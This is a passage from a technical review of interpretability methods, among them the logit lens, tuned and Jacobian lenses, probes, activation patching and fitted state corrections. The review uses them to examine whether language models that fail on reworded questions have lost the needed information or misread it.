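Results are more modest for factual questions. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for facts such as a person's birthplace. They studied the failures, where the model's top choice was not the first token of the correct answer. They counted a trained probe as finding the answer if it ranked the correct first token above those of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

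The probe found the answer in 27% to 31% of failures, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. So the models held some usable information about a fair number of the facts they got wrong, but the probe missed the answer in most failures. Ruscio and Thompson also found 18 to 45 pairs per model in which the model got a fact right in one prompt format and wrong in another.

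The share of failures that look like misreading also depends on the decoder. The logit lens found the answer in 23% to 42% of the failures, and a version with a trained correction for each layer found it in 33% to 43%. All three decoders agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

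## Comparing intermediate answers with the logit lens

A researcher can use the logit lens to read a model's intermediate answer without labels, whereas a probe's result depends on the label the researcher picks. Applying the lens at every layer to both wordings of a question lets the researcher look for the layer where the intermediate answers start to differ.

### From hidden state to disagreement

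Let h_l(P) be the hidden state at the decision token of prompt P after layer l. The lens applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and then the vocabulary projection. For a yes-or-no question, only two of the resulting scores matter, z_yes and z_no. Ignoring all other tokens and making the two probabilities add up to 1 gives

p_l(yes | P) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)) = σ(z_yes − z_no).

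Logit-lens disagreement at layer l is the average absolute difference between the two wordings over N questions:

D_l = (1/N) Σ |p_l(yes | P0) − p_l(yes | P1)|.

Using "no" instead of "yes" would give the same number.

The vocabulary projection has one row of weights for each token, so z_yes − z_no equals (w_yes − w_no) · norm(h_l). On yes-or-no questions, the lens is therefore a linear probe whose direction comes from the model's own weights instead of from training a probe. It misses any information orthogonal to that direction. *PatchLens* also warns that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

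Restricting the lens to the answer tokens can also mislead. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. In a 28-layer model, the lens gave the word almost no probability in the first 22 layers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.00003 at some layer and "no" has 0.00001, the formula gives "yes" 75%, although nearly all the probability is on other tokens. The total probability of the answer tokens is therefore worth reporting next to D_l.

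### Faults in the early layers

Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so the final projection normally receives h_l plus all the later updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. If the updates don't average to zero, the lens systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities from the lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

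Such a bias does not cancel out when we compare the probabilities of "yes" under two wordings. Suppose z_yes − z_no should be 1 for the original prompt and −1 for the reworded one. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.73 and 0.27, a disagreement of 0.46. If the lens adds 4 to both values of z_yes − z_no, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.95, and the disagreement shrinks to 0.04. If we compare z_yes − z_no directly, the added 4 cancels and the difference is still 2.

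Belrose and colleagues correct the bias with a tuned lens,

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l).

The vector b_l approximates the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_l converts the layer's encoding into the one the final projection uses. In the toy model, b_l could undo a shift and A_l a rotation, although the mismatch corrected here is between layers, not wordings. A_l and b_l were trained to reproduce the model's final output, with the model left unchanged. The resulting predictions were much less biased and closer to the model's output.

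*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to the tuned lens. It compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require the model to work out an unstated step before answering. For one prompt, the unstated step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" in the upper layers and meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from a much earlier layer, without showing "Mars". Over six sets of prompts, the tuned lens recovered the fewest intermediate concepts of the lenses compared.

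In the earliest layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of b_l, which is the same for every prompt. The disagreement measured with a tuned lens may therefore be close to zero in those layers, whatever the two hidden states contain.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third option, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies h_l by the average effect of a small change in h_l on the final state. It recovered more intermediate concepts than the other two. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. However, the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that on the much older GPT-2, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the target token about 100 times lower than the logit lens did. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit and Jacobian lenses are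 identical at the last layer.

The choice between the logit lens and a tuned lens can matter a lot for locating a divergence. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes "It was the best of times, it was the". The relevant processing appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with a tuned lens. The choice may matter less on yes-or-no questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 such prompts and found little change in its results, though it trained the tuned lens only once.

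There is also reason to expect the answers to two wordings to diverge late, whichever lens is used. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that models rank the permitted answers highest in the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second half. On film reviews, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues also tested the two stages without a lens, by copying a hidden state from a film-review question into an exam question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one. The model could therefore understand two wordings differently long before its preferred answers differ.

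### A worked example

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" and the model has four layers. The table gives the probability the logit lens assigns to "yes" for the original prompt and for two invented rewordings. The model misreads one rewording, and the other omits the content needed to answer.

| Layer | Original | Misread | Disagreement | Content lost | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
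| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In both cases the disagreement jumps at layer 3, which shows where the divergence occurs but not why. Because the disagreement is measured as an absolute value, a rewording that turns a wrong answer into a right one adds as much to it as a rewording that does the reverse.

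The separate probabilities are more informative than the disagreement, because the misread prompt ends up favouring "no" while the other stays evenly split. But this difference doesn't reliably distinguish the two explanations. In the toy model's rotated state, the answer is fully present but the read-out receives zero, which gives 0.50 at the last layer. A state that contains only noise can push the probability either way.

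Low disagreement does not show that the model is working properly either. If the model assigns a probability of 0.50 under both wordings, or defaults to "no" at 0.95 under both, the disagreement is zero even though neither answer depends on the question. In *Caliper*, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every question with invented names, so its answers to the two wordings agreed perfectly but contained no information about the questions.

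*Hallucination-R1* (2026) plots curves like these for real factual questions and their paraphrases. At each layer, it takes the log-probability of the correct answer's first token and subtracts the log-probability of the first token of the wrong answer the model gave to the paraphrase. The curves for the two wordings stay close in the early and middle layers and separate in the later ones, where the model favours the correct answer for the original question and the wrong answer for the paraphrase.

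The curves' endpoints follow from how the examples were chosen, since the wrong answer in the comparison is the one the model gave to the paraphrase. Only the path to the endpoints can therefore be evidence of misreading, and the logit lens is least reliable in the layers where the two curves coincide. Similar caution applies to the "first divergence layer" in *Fragile Reasoning*, the earliest layer at which the top token differs between the wordings. In early layers the top token may be noise, so it can differ for reasons unrelated to the answer.

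### Disagreement and similarity at the last layer

Yu reports these last-layer averages on 200 CLadder questions before retraining. The cosine similarity compares the two wordings' hidden states at the decision token.

| Model | Disagreement | Cosine similarity | Wording gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.044 | 0.990 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.155 | 0.963 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.173 | 0.979 | 3.5 |
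| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.960 | −2.0 |

After the last layer there are no more updates to leave out, so the lens is the same as the model's read-out. *Semantic Gravity Wells* confirmed for every prompt that the two give the same probabilities. Yu's final disagreement values are therefore the average change in the output probabilities, and can be calculated without the hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rewording moved the probability of an answer by 15.5 percentage points on average. This measures the effect of rewording in more detail than accuracy does, but it can't favour either explanation of that effect. Yu also plots disagreement at every layer, and calculating those curves does require the hidden states.

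The disagreement doesn't track the wording gap either. Qwen2.5-14B has the highest disagreement but a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B has a disagreement of 0.136 even though it did slightly better on the reworded prompts. This is possible because disagreement includes changes in both directions, as well as changes too small to alter the answer. Phi-3-mini's low disagreement isn't good evidence of robustness. It answered 58.5% of the original questions and 54.0% of the reworded ones correctly, so it may have had about equally little information about the answer in both cases.

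Very different patterns can also produce the same average. A value of 0.155 could mean that every question moves by 15.5 points, or that 31% of them move by 50 points and the rest don't move at all. A histogram would show which of these patterns occurred.

The cosine similarities look reassuringly high, but they are compatible with opposite answers. Take two states, (20, 1) and (20, −1), and a read-out that computes z_yes − z_no as twice the second coordinate. The cosine similarity is

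(20 × 20 − 1 × 1) / (20² + 1²) = 399/401 = 0.995,

while the probability of "yes" is 0.88 for one state and 0.12 for the other. The large coordinate dominates the cosine and plays no part in the answer.

Real hidden states can have a similar imbalance. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two coordinates that dominated the variation between states from layer 4 onwards. If a rewording does not change such coordinates, the cosine will stay near 1 almost regardless of changes in the other few thousand. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) also describes similar states with different outputs, for words with several senses.

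Interpreting a cosine of 0.96 requires knowing the typical value for two unrelated CLadder questions. That value could also be high, since the questions share templates and end with the same instruction. The cosine also depends on how much text the edit changes. On e-CARE, where the edit replaces every noun, Yu found cosines of only 0.90 to 0.92 in the three Qwen models.

### How sure is the model when its answer flips?

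*Caliper* measures confidence as the larger of the two answer probabilities, so confidence can never be below 0.5. Yu and Zhou print three flipped questions, which Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly only in the original wording. When they were reworded, the model's confidence fell from 0.995 to 0.527, from 1.000 to 0.547, and from 0.988 to 0.547.

These examples seem to support information loss more strongly than they do, because Yu and Zhou chose them for having the largest drops in confidence. A model that has lost the information it needs should be close to 50–50, but since confidence can't go below 0.5, the largest drops will always end near 0.5 anyway. If a model went from 99% sure of the right answer to 95% sure of the wrong one, its confidence would fall by only 0.04, and the question would not be chosen.

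The average drop on flipped interventional questions was much smaller. For Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.135, compared with 0.025 on questions the model answered correctly both times. A drop of 0.135 could end anywhere from 0.5 to 0.865, so the typical flipped answer may not have been close to 0.5.

In all five smaller models, confidence fell two to five times as much on the flipped questions as on the unflipped ones. Yu and Zhou argue that random degradation would have lowered it equally in both groups, and conclude that the models gave their wrong answers with "conscious uncertainty". But random noise can also change confidence unequally. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 on every question, and a rewording randomly adds or subtracts 0.25. Half of the answers stay correct, and their confidence rises to 0.95. For the other half, the probability of the correct answer falls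 to 0.45, so the model switches to the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.55. The groups differ because an answer flips only when the probability of the correct answer falls below 0.5.

The three printed questions still support information loss, though for a different reason. In two of them, the reworded text is damaged, so hesitation is a sensible response. One is the coffee question. The other originally asks whether taking all assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles, but the rewording uses X3 for freckles in the premises and then asks about the chance of X2, which stands for the treatment. The third question, about the sister and cholesterol, leaves out the causal graph. None of the three is a good example of a model misreading a complete prompt.

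For complete prompts, near-even probabilities for "yes" and "no" are only weak evidence of information loss. A misread state also produces them if the signal has rotated to be nearly orthogonal to w_yes − w_no. A model with no information may also be confident, for example because it gives every question the same default answer. Confident errors would be stronger evidence of misreading if they occurred on both "yes" and "no" questions, because a single default answer couldn't produce both. Checking this requires the probability of the correct answer on each flipped question, since confidence alone doesn't show which answer was more probable.

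### Reading the lens together with probes

In models such as Llama and Qwen, the final normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. The division doesn't change the sign of z_yes − z_no, and the reweighting is linear, so the lens chooses between "yes" and "no" by a linear rule. A new linear probe trained well for the same answer on the same layer and token should therefore do at least as well as the lens, just as it should do at least as well as a transferred probe.

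Comparing the lens with a probe on the reworded prompts can separate the two rewordings in the worked example. Suppose new probes for the correct answer, trained on layer 4, score 92% on prompts like the misread one and 51% on prompts like the one that lost its content. Lens disagreement is high in both cases, but a linear decoder can still recover the answer only in the misread case. As with any failed probe, the 51% score doesn't establish that the answer was erased.

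How to interpret a successful probe depends on the layer. At the last layer, an accurate probe and an inaccurate lens mean that the model's fixed projection misses information that a newly fitted one can find, as Li and colleagues found with their science questions. At an earlier layer, the answer may not yet be in its output form, so the original prompts serve as a check. If the lens also fails on them at that layer while the probe succeeds, the failure is not due to the rewording.

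The lens alone is sometimes informative. If the probability of the correct answer on a reworded prompt went from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.60 and then 0.40 across layers, the final projection could have decoded the answer before later layers made it less likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports a similar late reversal, in which the probability of a forbidden word peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed the instruction to avoid it. With dozens of layers, however, the correct answer will lead at some layer by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the layer using separate questions and check that the lens beats chance there on both "yes" and "no" questions.

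A tuned lens is a poor substitute for the probe in these comparisons. It is trained to match the model's own output, including the mistakes, so it is suited to predicting the model's answer and not to finding a correct answer that the model fails to give.

Yu's published probe and lens results can't be interpreted together in this way, because the probe predicts variable names while the lens decodes answers. Both measurements would apply to the same failure if the probe instead predicted which outcome is more likely and were tested on the questions whose answers flipped.

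## Copying and correcting internal states

Probes and the logit lens only read hidden states. Activation patching changes them, by overwriting a hidden state in one run with the state from another. For the alarm question it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the decision token's hidden state after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the reworded prompt up to the same layer.
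3. Replace the decision token's state with the stored one, and leave all other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answer with those of the two ordinary runs.

The run that supplies the state is called the donor. If the patched run gives the original answer, the donated state was sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the reverse experiment, copying from the failing run into the working one, instead tests whether a state is necessary for the right answer. They also point out that a patched state reflects everything the earlier layers computed. A patch near the output can therefore restore an answer even if the original fault occurred much earlier.

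A late patch is also partly guaranteed to work, because a patch at the last layer would reduce the difference between two prompts' outputs to zero whatever had caused it. This weakens the evidence from Liu and Chu, who overwrote the states of one prompt template with those of another and took the results as confirmation that the distance between states causes prompt sensitivity. In Qwen1.5-4B, the two templates' log-probabilities for the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average. Patching reduced this to 1.66 at a quarter of the model's depth, 1.06 at half and 0.73 at three quarters.

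### Original answers in reworded runs

Yu patched three unmodified models on 200 held-out CLadder questions. In the table, agreement is the share of questions on which the patched run on the reworded prompt gives the same answer as the run on the original prompt. A depth of 0.8 means 80% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Accuracy, patched at 0.8 | Agreement at 0.6 | Agreement at 0.8 | Agreement at 1.0 |
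|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.615 | 0.535 | 0.605 | 84.5% | 97% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.645 | 90.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

A check on 500 questions gave similar agreement at 0.8, with an interval of 95.4% to 98.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These percentages are less striking when compared with the agreement without any patch. Yu's standard errors for the wording gaps imply that the two unpatched runs already agree on about 86% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, 85% for the 14B model and 74% for Llama. The patch at 0.8 therefore changed the most answers in Llama. Llama's accuracy hardly moved because the rewording had turned about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, and the patch reversed changes in both directions.

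In Qwen2.5-7B, patching at 0.6 of the model's depth barely changed agreement. Most of the difference between the two answers must therefore reach the decision token between 0.6 and 0.8 of the depth, roughly layers 17 to 22 of 28.

The rise in accuracy from 0.535 to 0.605 isn't separate evidence, because a patch that copied every original answer would give exactly 0.615, the accuracy on the original prompts, whatever caused the gap.

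### A donor from another question

A patch simultaneously disturbs the run and brings in both the donor's answer and the content of its question. Control donors help separate these effects.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example of why copying experiments need controls. Copying attention-head outputs from a problem about adding clock times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. A control donor that required the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, so the patch had transferred something broader than the instruction to add. Without that control, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that the heads carried the instruction.

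Yu ran donor controls on Qwen2.5-7B at a depth of 0.8. All donors are states from original prompts.

| Donor | Agreement with the question's original answer | Agreement with the donor's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 97% | 97% | 0.605 |
| Another question, same answer from the model | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.620 |
| Random other question | 68.5% | 93% | 0.510 |
| Another question, different answer from the model | 17.5% | 82.5% | 0.410 |

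The controls rule out a general disturbance, because the output follows the donor's answer. They also show that a state from an unrelated question works as well as one from the matching question, provided that the model answered both the same way. So on these yes-or-no questions, the patch seems to transfer little more than a "yes" or a "no".

The random donor's 68.5% mostly reflects how often two questions happen to get the same answer. Yu treats it as the floor for an uninformative state, but a state that imposes its own answer 93% of the time is informative. Given the other rows, we would expect 68.5% if about 65% of the random donors shared the recipient's original answer. If the model had said "yes" and "no" equally often, the floor would be about 57%.

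Yu also reports an unexplained result at full depth. After the last layer, the answer depends only on the decision token's state, so overwriting that state should always reproduce the original answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves the final block out of its patching experiments for this reason. Yet Yu found agreement of only 63.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, far below the agreement without a patch, and 90.5% for the 14B model.

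One possible cause is that a widely used software library returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation. If Yu stored that version and inserted it before the normalisation, the model would have normalised it twice, which reweights the coordinates and can change the answer. That mistake would not affect the patches at 0.8. A simple check is to copy a run's own state back into itself, which should change nothing. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a difference of exactly 0.0 for this check.

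### The donor can supply the answer

Yu concludes that the decision token's state is a causal control point for the answer, and the control experiments support this. But Yu also cites patching, together with probe transfer, as evidence that the reworded prompt's representation retains recoverable information. Patching can't show this, because it overwrites that representation.

In the toy model, the patch replaces the reworded run's state with (2y, 0). The read-out then gives the right answer whether the old state was rotated, shifted, item-dependent or pure noise. Because the patch supplies an intact state from outside the reworded run, it corrects the answer both when the information was lost and when it was present but misread.

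Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026), in *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, tested this objection on models that answer questions about a passage shown as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.905 in English and 0.338 in Thai, on a scale that gives partial credit. To test whether the model knew the answers but couldn't express them in Thai, the team overwrote the last state of the Thai run with that of the English run on the same question. Across three models, the output then at least partly matched the correct English answer on 15% to 43% of the failed Thai questions.

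When the English donors came from other questions, the outputs still switched largely to Latin script, but matches fell to 4.4–5.3%, and none was exact. Most of the apparent recovery had therefore come from the donor. This control is more informative than Yu's because the questions are open-ended and rarely share an answer.

Yu's patches narrow down where the fault lies. When the original state is patched in 0.8 of the way through the network, the last layers produce the original answer, even though all the other positions still come from the reworded prompt. So the placeholders at those positions don't stop the last layers from working. Either the reworded state at that depth lacks the answer, or it holds the answer in a form those layers can't use.

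### Patches that would discriminate better

**Earlier layers and other positions.** Patching only the decision token reveals little in early layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that patching a single position had no effect in the first 18 layers, because later layers could still get the instruction from elsewhere in the prompt. Patching different positions is more informative because it can track the information as it moves.

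Khan and colleagues did this with Laya, a small model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. They paired the names with the wrong descriptions, then restored states from the original input. Restoring the name tokens recovered 93% of the lost preference for the correct description at layer 12, but only 17% at layer 20. Restoring the marker tokens, which Laya uses to compute its scores, recovered 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16, so the names' influence had moved to the markers between those layers.

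For the alarm question, restoring the states at the placeholders in an early layer would mostly just put the names back. The percentages are a better target because their text is the same in both prompts. If restoring only their states corrected the answer, the rewording must have disturbed how the model processes the numbers. That would show where the fault is, but the donor states could still be supplying information that was lost in the reworded run.

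A donor question whose answer differs from the recipient's can help show whether a patched state carries the finished answer or only a fact used to reach it. For example, the donor could be the original alarm question with "less likely" changed to "more likely", so its answer is "yes". The recipient is the reworded question with "less likely", whose answer is "no". If the patched state carries the finished answer, the output will be "yes". If it carries only the fact that ringing is more likely, later layers can combine that fact with the recipient's "less likely" and output "no".

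*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses donors of this kind. In the 1,994 cases where copying and recombining predicted different outputs, its main models gave the recombined answer 1,969 times and the donor's answer 12 times. With donors for which the two predictions matched, the output "followed the donor" in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, which doesn't distinguish copying from recombining.

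Another useful check is to patch a question whose answer shouldn't change. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, study questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where models overlook that the car has to be there. They copied the final state from a version that states the constraint into the ordinary question. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the preference for the right answer by 6.4 nats, but by only −0.84 nats on control questions without the constraint, so the patch didn't push every question towards the same answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, it moved the preference by −0.07 nats, although a probe at the same layer detected with 88% accuracy whether the constraint applied. Because the copied state came from text that states the constraint, the successful patch doesn't show that Qwen3-14B had inferred it from the ordinary question.

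The reverse patch copies the reworded prompt's state into the original run, and so tests the state in dispute. If the answer stays right, either the reworded state was adequate or the original run compensated using information from other positions. If the answer turns wrong, the layers above could not use the state, which is consistent with both information loss and misalignment. The result also depends on the layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* patched in both directions between two contexts and found that late states determined the output almost completely, so a late reverse patch would mostly copy the wrong answer.

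**Back-patching** copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt, so the model processes that state further. It needs no donor prompt, so if it corrected the answer to a reworded question, the correction could not have come from the original prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced the method for questions that require two facts in sequence, and found that rerunning part of the computation was often enough to get the answer.

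Choosing the layers is difficult. In *Racing Thoughts* (2024), searching for the best pair of layers for each question improved accuracy by more than 30%, but no single pair came close to that. For many yes-or-no questions, such a search would find a pair that works only by luck. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) used fixed pairs and, as a control, copied from a donor that had a different answer. In one run, copying layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 7.7 points and copying layer 19 to layer 10 beat it by 1.4. In the next run, the advantages were 2.8 and 8.8 points. The paper concludes that effects of this size aren't reliable.

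A researcher could also replace only the component that a probe identifies, such as which outcome is more likely, and leave the rest of the reworded state in place. The researcher would need to check that the edit is strong enough. When Khan and colleagues removed a probe's direction from Laya's states, no answers changed, but the edit had shifted the relevant scores by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for a random direction. They drew no conclusion from the result. Quirke cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that the opposite error is also possible, because an edit to part of a state can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

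### One correction for every question

Researchers can also avoid the donor problem by fitting a single correction and applying it to every reworded state. At test time the correction's only input is the reworded state, so if it repairs answers to new questions, that state must have contained the information needed to answer them.

Yu fitted such corrections on pairs of decision-token states from 500 CLadder questions. The simplest is a mean shift,

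T(h) = h + b,

where b is the average difference between the original and the reworded states. The next is a low-rank affine map,

T(h) = h + C_k h + b,

where the matrix C_k can adjust the state using only k independent directions. Yu chose it by least squares, to bring the corrected states as close as possible to the original ones. The limit on k matters because an unrestricted matrix for Qwen2.5-7B would have about 12.8 million entries, far too many to estimate from 500 pairs. Yu also tried a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear corrections.

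The table shows the read-out's accuracy in the toy model after each kind of correction, assuming enough training pairs.

| Reworded state | Mean shift | Linear map | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased: noise only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rotated: (0, 2y) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted: (2y − 3, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Item-dependent: (2ys, 2s) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the rewording had added the same vector to every state, as in the shifted case, subtracting that vector would have closed the gap. This would have been strong evidence of misalignment, because one constant vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that across 36 datasets about a chatbot's behaviour, adding a fixed vector was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of states pointed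 in similar directions. Checking whether the differences between the two wordings' states also point in similar directions would show in advance whether a mean shift could plausibly work.

In Yu's experiments, the mean shift changed neither the gap nor the accuracy on reworded prompts. Maps of rank 4 and above lowered accuracy. The table gives the results for rank 8 at a depth of 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy on reworded CLadder | CLadder gap (points) | CRASS gap (points) |
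|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.53 → 0.52 | −10.5 → −9.0 | 21.5 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.52 | −1.5 → −0.5 | 32.0 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.48 | 8.0 → 13.5 | 33.5 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 → 0.48 | 4.5 → 16.5 | 27.5 → 26.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.56 → 0.48 | 3.0 → 9.5 | 28.5 → 23.5 |

The accuracies after correction are suspiciously uniform. Two models end at 0.52 and three at 0.48, as would happen if some answered "yes" to everything and the others "no". Least squares can cause this because, when the reworded states don't predict the original ones linearly, the best-fitting map sends every state towards the same average. In the toy model, this happens in both the erased and the item-dependent case.

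Least squares also gives every coordinate of the state equal weight, whether or not it affects the answer. If the direction that separates "yes" from "no" accounts for little of the variation between states, the map can fit well overall and still get that direction wrong. A correction trained directly on the answers would be a fairer test.

The neural network did little better on the causal benchmarks. Yu tried linear maps and networks at four depths and reports the best result for each benchmark. On CLadder, the gap fell from 8.0 to 5.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 4.5 for the 14B model. On CRASS, it fell from 33.5 to 31.0 for the 7B model and from 27.5 to 26.0 for the 14B model. One network more than doubled the 14B model's CRASS gap, to 59.0. No correction of the hidden state could succeed on the CRASS questions whose answers the rewording deleted.

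Yu infers that the misalignment differs from item to item and that repairing it therefore requires changing the weights. The item-dependent toy state shows what such misalignment could look like. But the same corrections also fail on the erased state, so their failure fits information loss equally well. In the summary of the tests, Yu lists a successful fixed map as a result that would count against the misalignment account. Such a map would have counted against only the item-dependent version, and it would have been the study's best evidence that the reworded states still held the answers.

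Nonesung and colleagues had slightly more success adding a fixed vector, the average difference between English and Thai or Hindi states, to the states of new questions. This recovered 4.5 to 8.3 percentage points more of the failures than adding a random vector of the same length, or 1.0 to 6.0 points if only exact answers count. These gains are much smaller than those from matched donors, but a single question's donor can't explain them.

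Yu's maps worked better outside causal reasoning. On logical deduction, where the rewording replaces the names of the objects to be put in order, the best map reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 9.0 to 1.0 points and raised its accuracy on reworded prompts from 0.64 to 0.73. On questions about coloured objects, the gap fell from 20 to 5 points for the 7B model and from 50 to 20 for the 14B model, although there were 20 questions, so each was worth 5 points. Yu found that corrections involving fewer directions were not easier to learn, since the corrections for CLadder involved fewer directions than those for either task where the maps helped.

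The logical-deduction result is the best sign of misalignment in these experiments, since the map corrected each state without access to the original prompt. But Yu notes that the starting gaps come from the questions used to fit the maps. If the corrected gaps do too, the network may have memorised where each state should go, and the result would need repeating on new questions.

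## Weak task signals and narrow margins as further explanations

Yu's corrections assume that a rewording moves the answer to a different place in the hidden state. A rewording could also leave the answer in place but weaken its signal, so that something unrelated determines the output.

To add this to the toy model, let n be a number unrelated to the answer, equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Under the original wording the state is (2y + n, n), and the sign of the first coordinate is always right because n is too small to change it. Suppose the rewording cuts the signal to a quarter, which gives (0.5y + n, n). The read-out is now wrong whenever n is larger than the signal and opposite in sign, which happens on a quarter of questions, so its accuracy falls to 75%. A linear probe that learned on original prompts to subtract the second coordinate from the first gets 0.5y on reworded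 ones, so it is still always right. In the rotated, shifted and item-dependent cases, by contrast, the probe trained on original prompts failed along with the read-out.

If the second coordinate no longer held n, no decoder could exceed 75% accuracy, and half of the original 1 bit would be lost. A weak signal is therefore information loss if nothing can separate it from the interference. If a probe can separate them, the encoding has hardly changed, and the model is decoding it incorrectly.

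### Attention heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak signal of this kind, though for the task rather than the answer. The study compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that only give examples of it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). It covered 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, such as capitals, antonyms, plurals and translation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms for the same words differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

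To find where a model represents the task, they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and listed the ten highest-ranked tokens. They then checked whether any of these tokens was on a list of words for the task, such as "city" and "capital". A head with a match on at least 10% of the prompts in one style is called a lexical task head for that style. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" for capital questions in both styles, and "companies" for questions about who makes a product. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

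The team then averaged these heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled the average up and inserted it into a prompt that doesn't mention a task, such as "Japan:". This raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the average came from instructions or examples. An average from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect.

Fewer of these heads were active on prompts that the model got wrong, and their outputs were smaller. Adding examples to a prompt strengthened them, and in 14 of the 17 tasks this strength rose with accuracy. Yang and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with the scaled-up average from successful ones, which corrected some of the failures. In a separate group of heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, more heads then produced the correct answer.

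This repair avoids half of the donor problem, because an average over many countries contains no particular city. If the model then answers "Tokyo", it must have got the answer from its own processing of "Japan". But the average supplies the task, so the repair would work just as well under information loss, where the failed prompt leaves no trace of the task in the model.

A better test would use no donor and instead multiply the heads' own outputs on the failed prompt. This should help if the task signal is present but weak, but not if it is missing, since there would be nothing to amplify. The size of the multiplier would matter. When the team strengthened the heads for Python by a moderate factor, the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but with a large factor it only repeated the word "Python".

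The smaller number of active heads on failed prompts could also reflect misalignment. The logit lens detects a task only if the head encodes it in the direction of a suitable word, so a head that encoded the same task differently would not be counted. Training a new probe for the task on the heads' outputs for failed prompts could test this.

### Competing tasks

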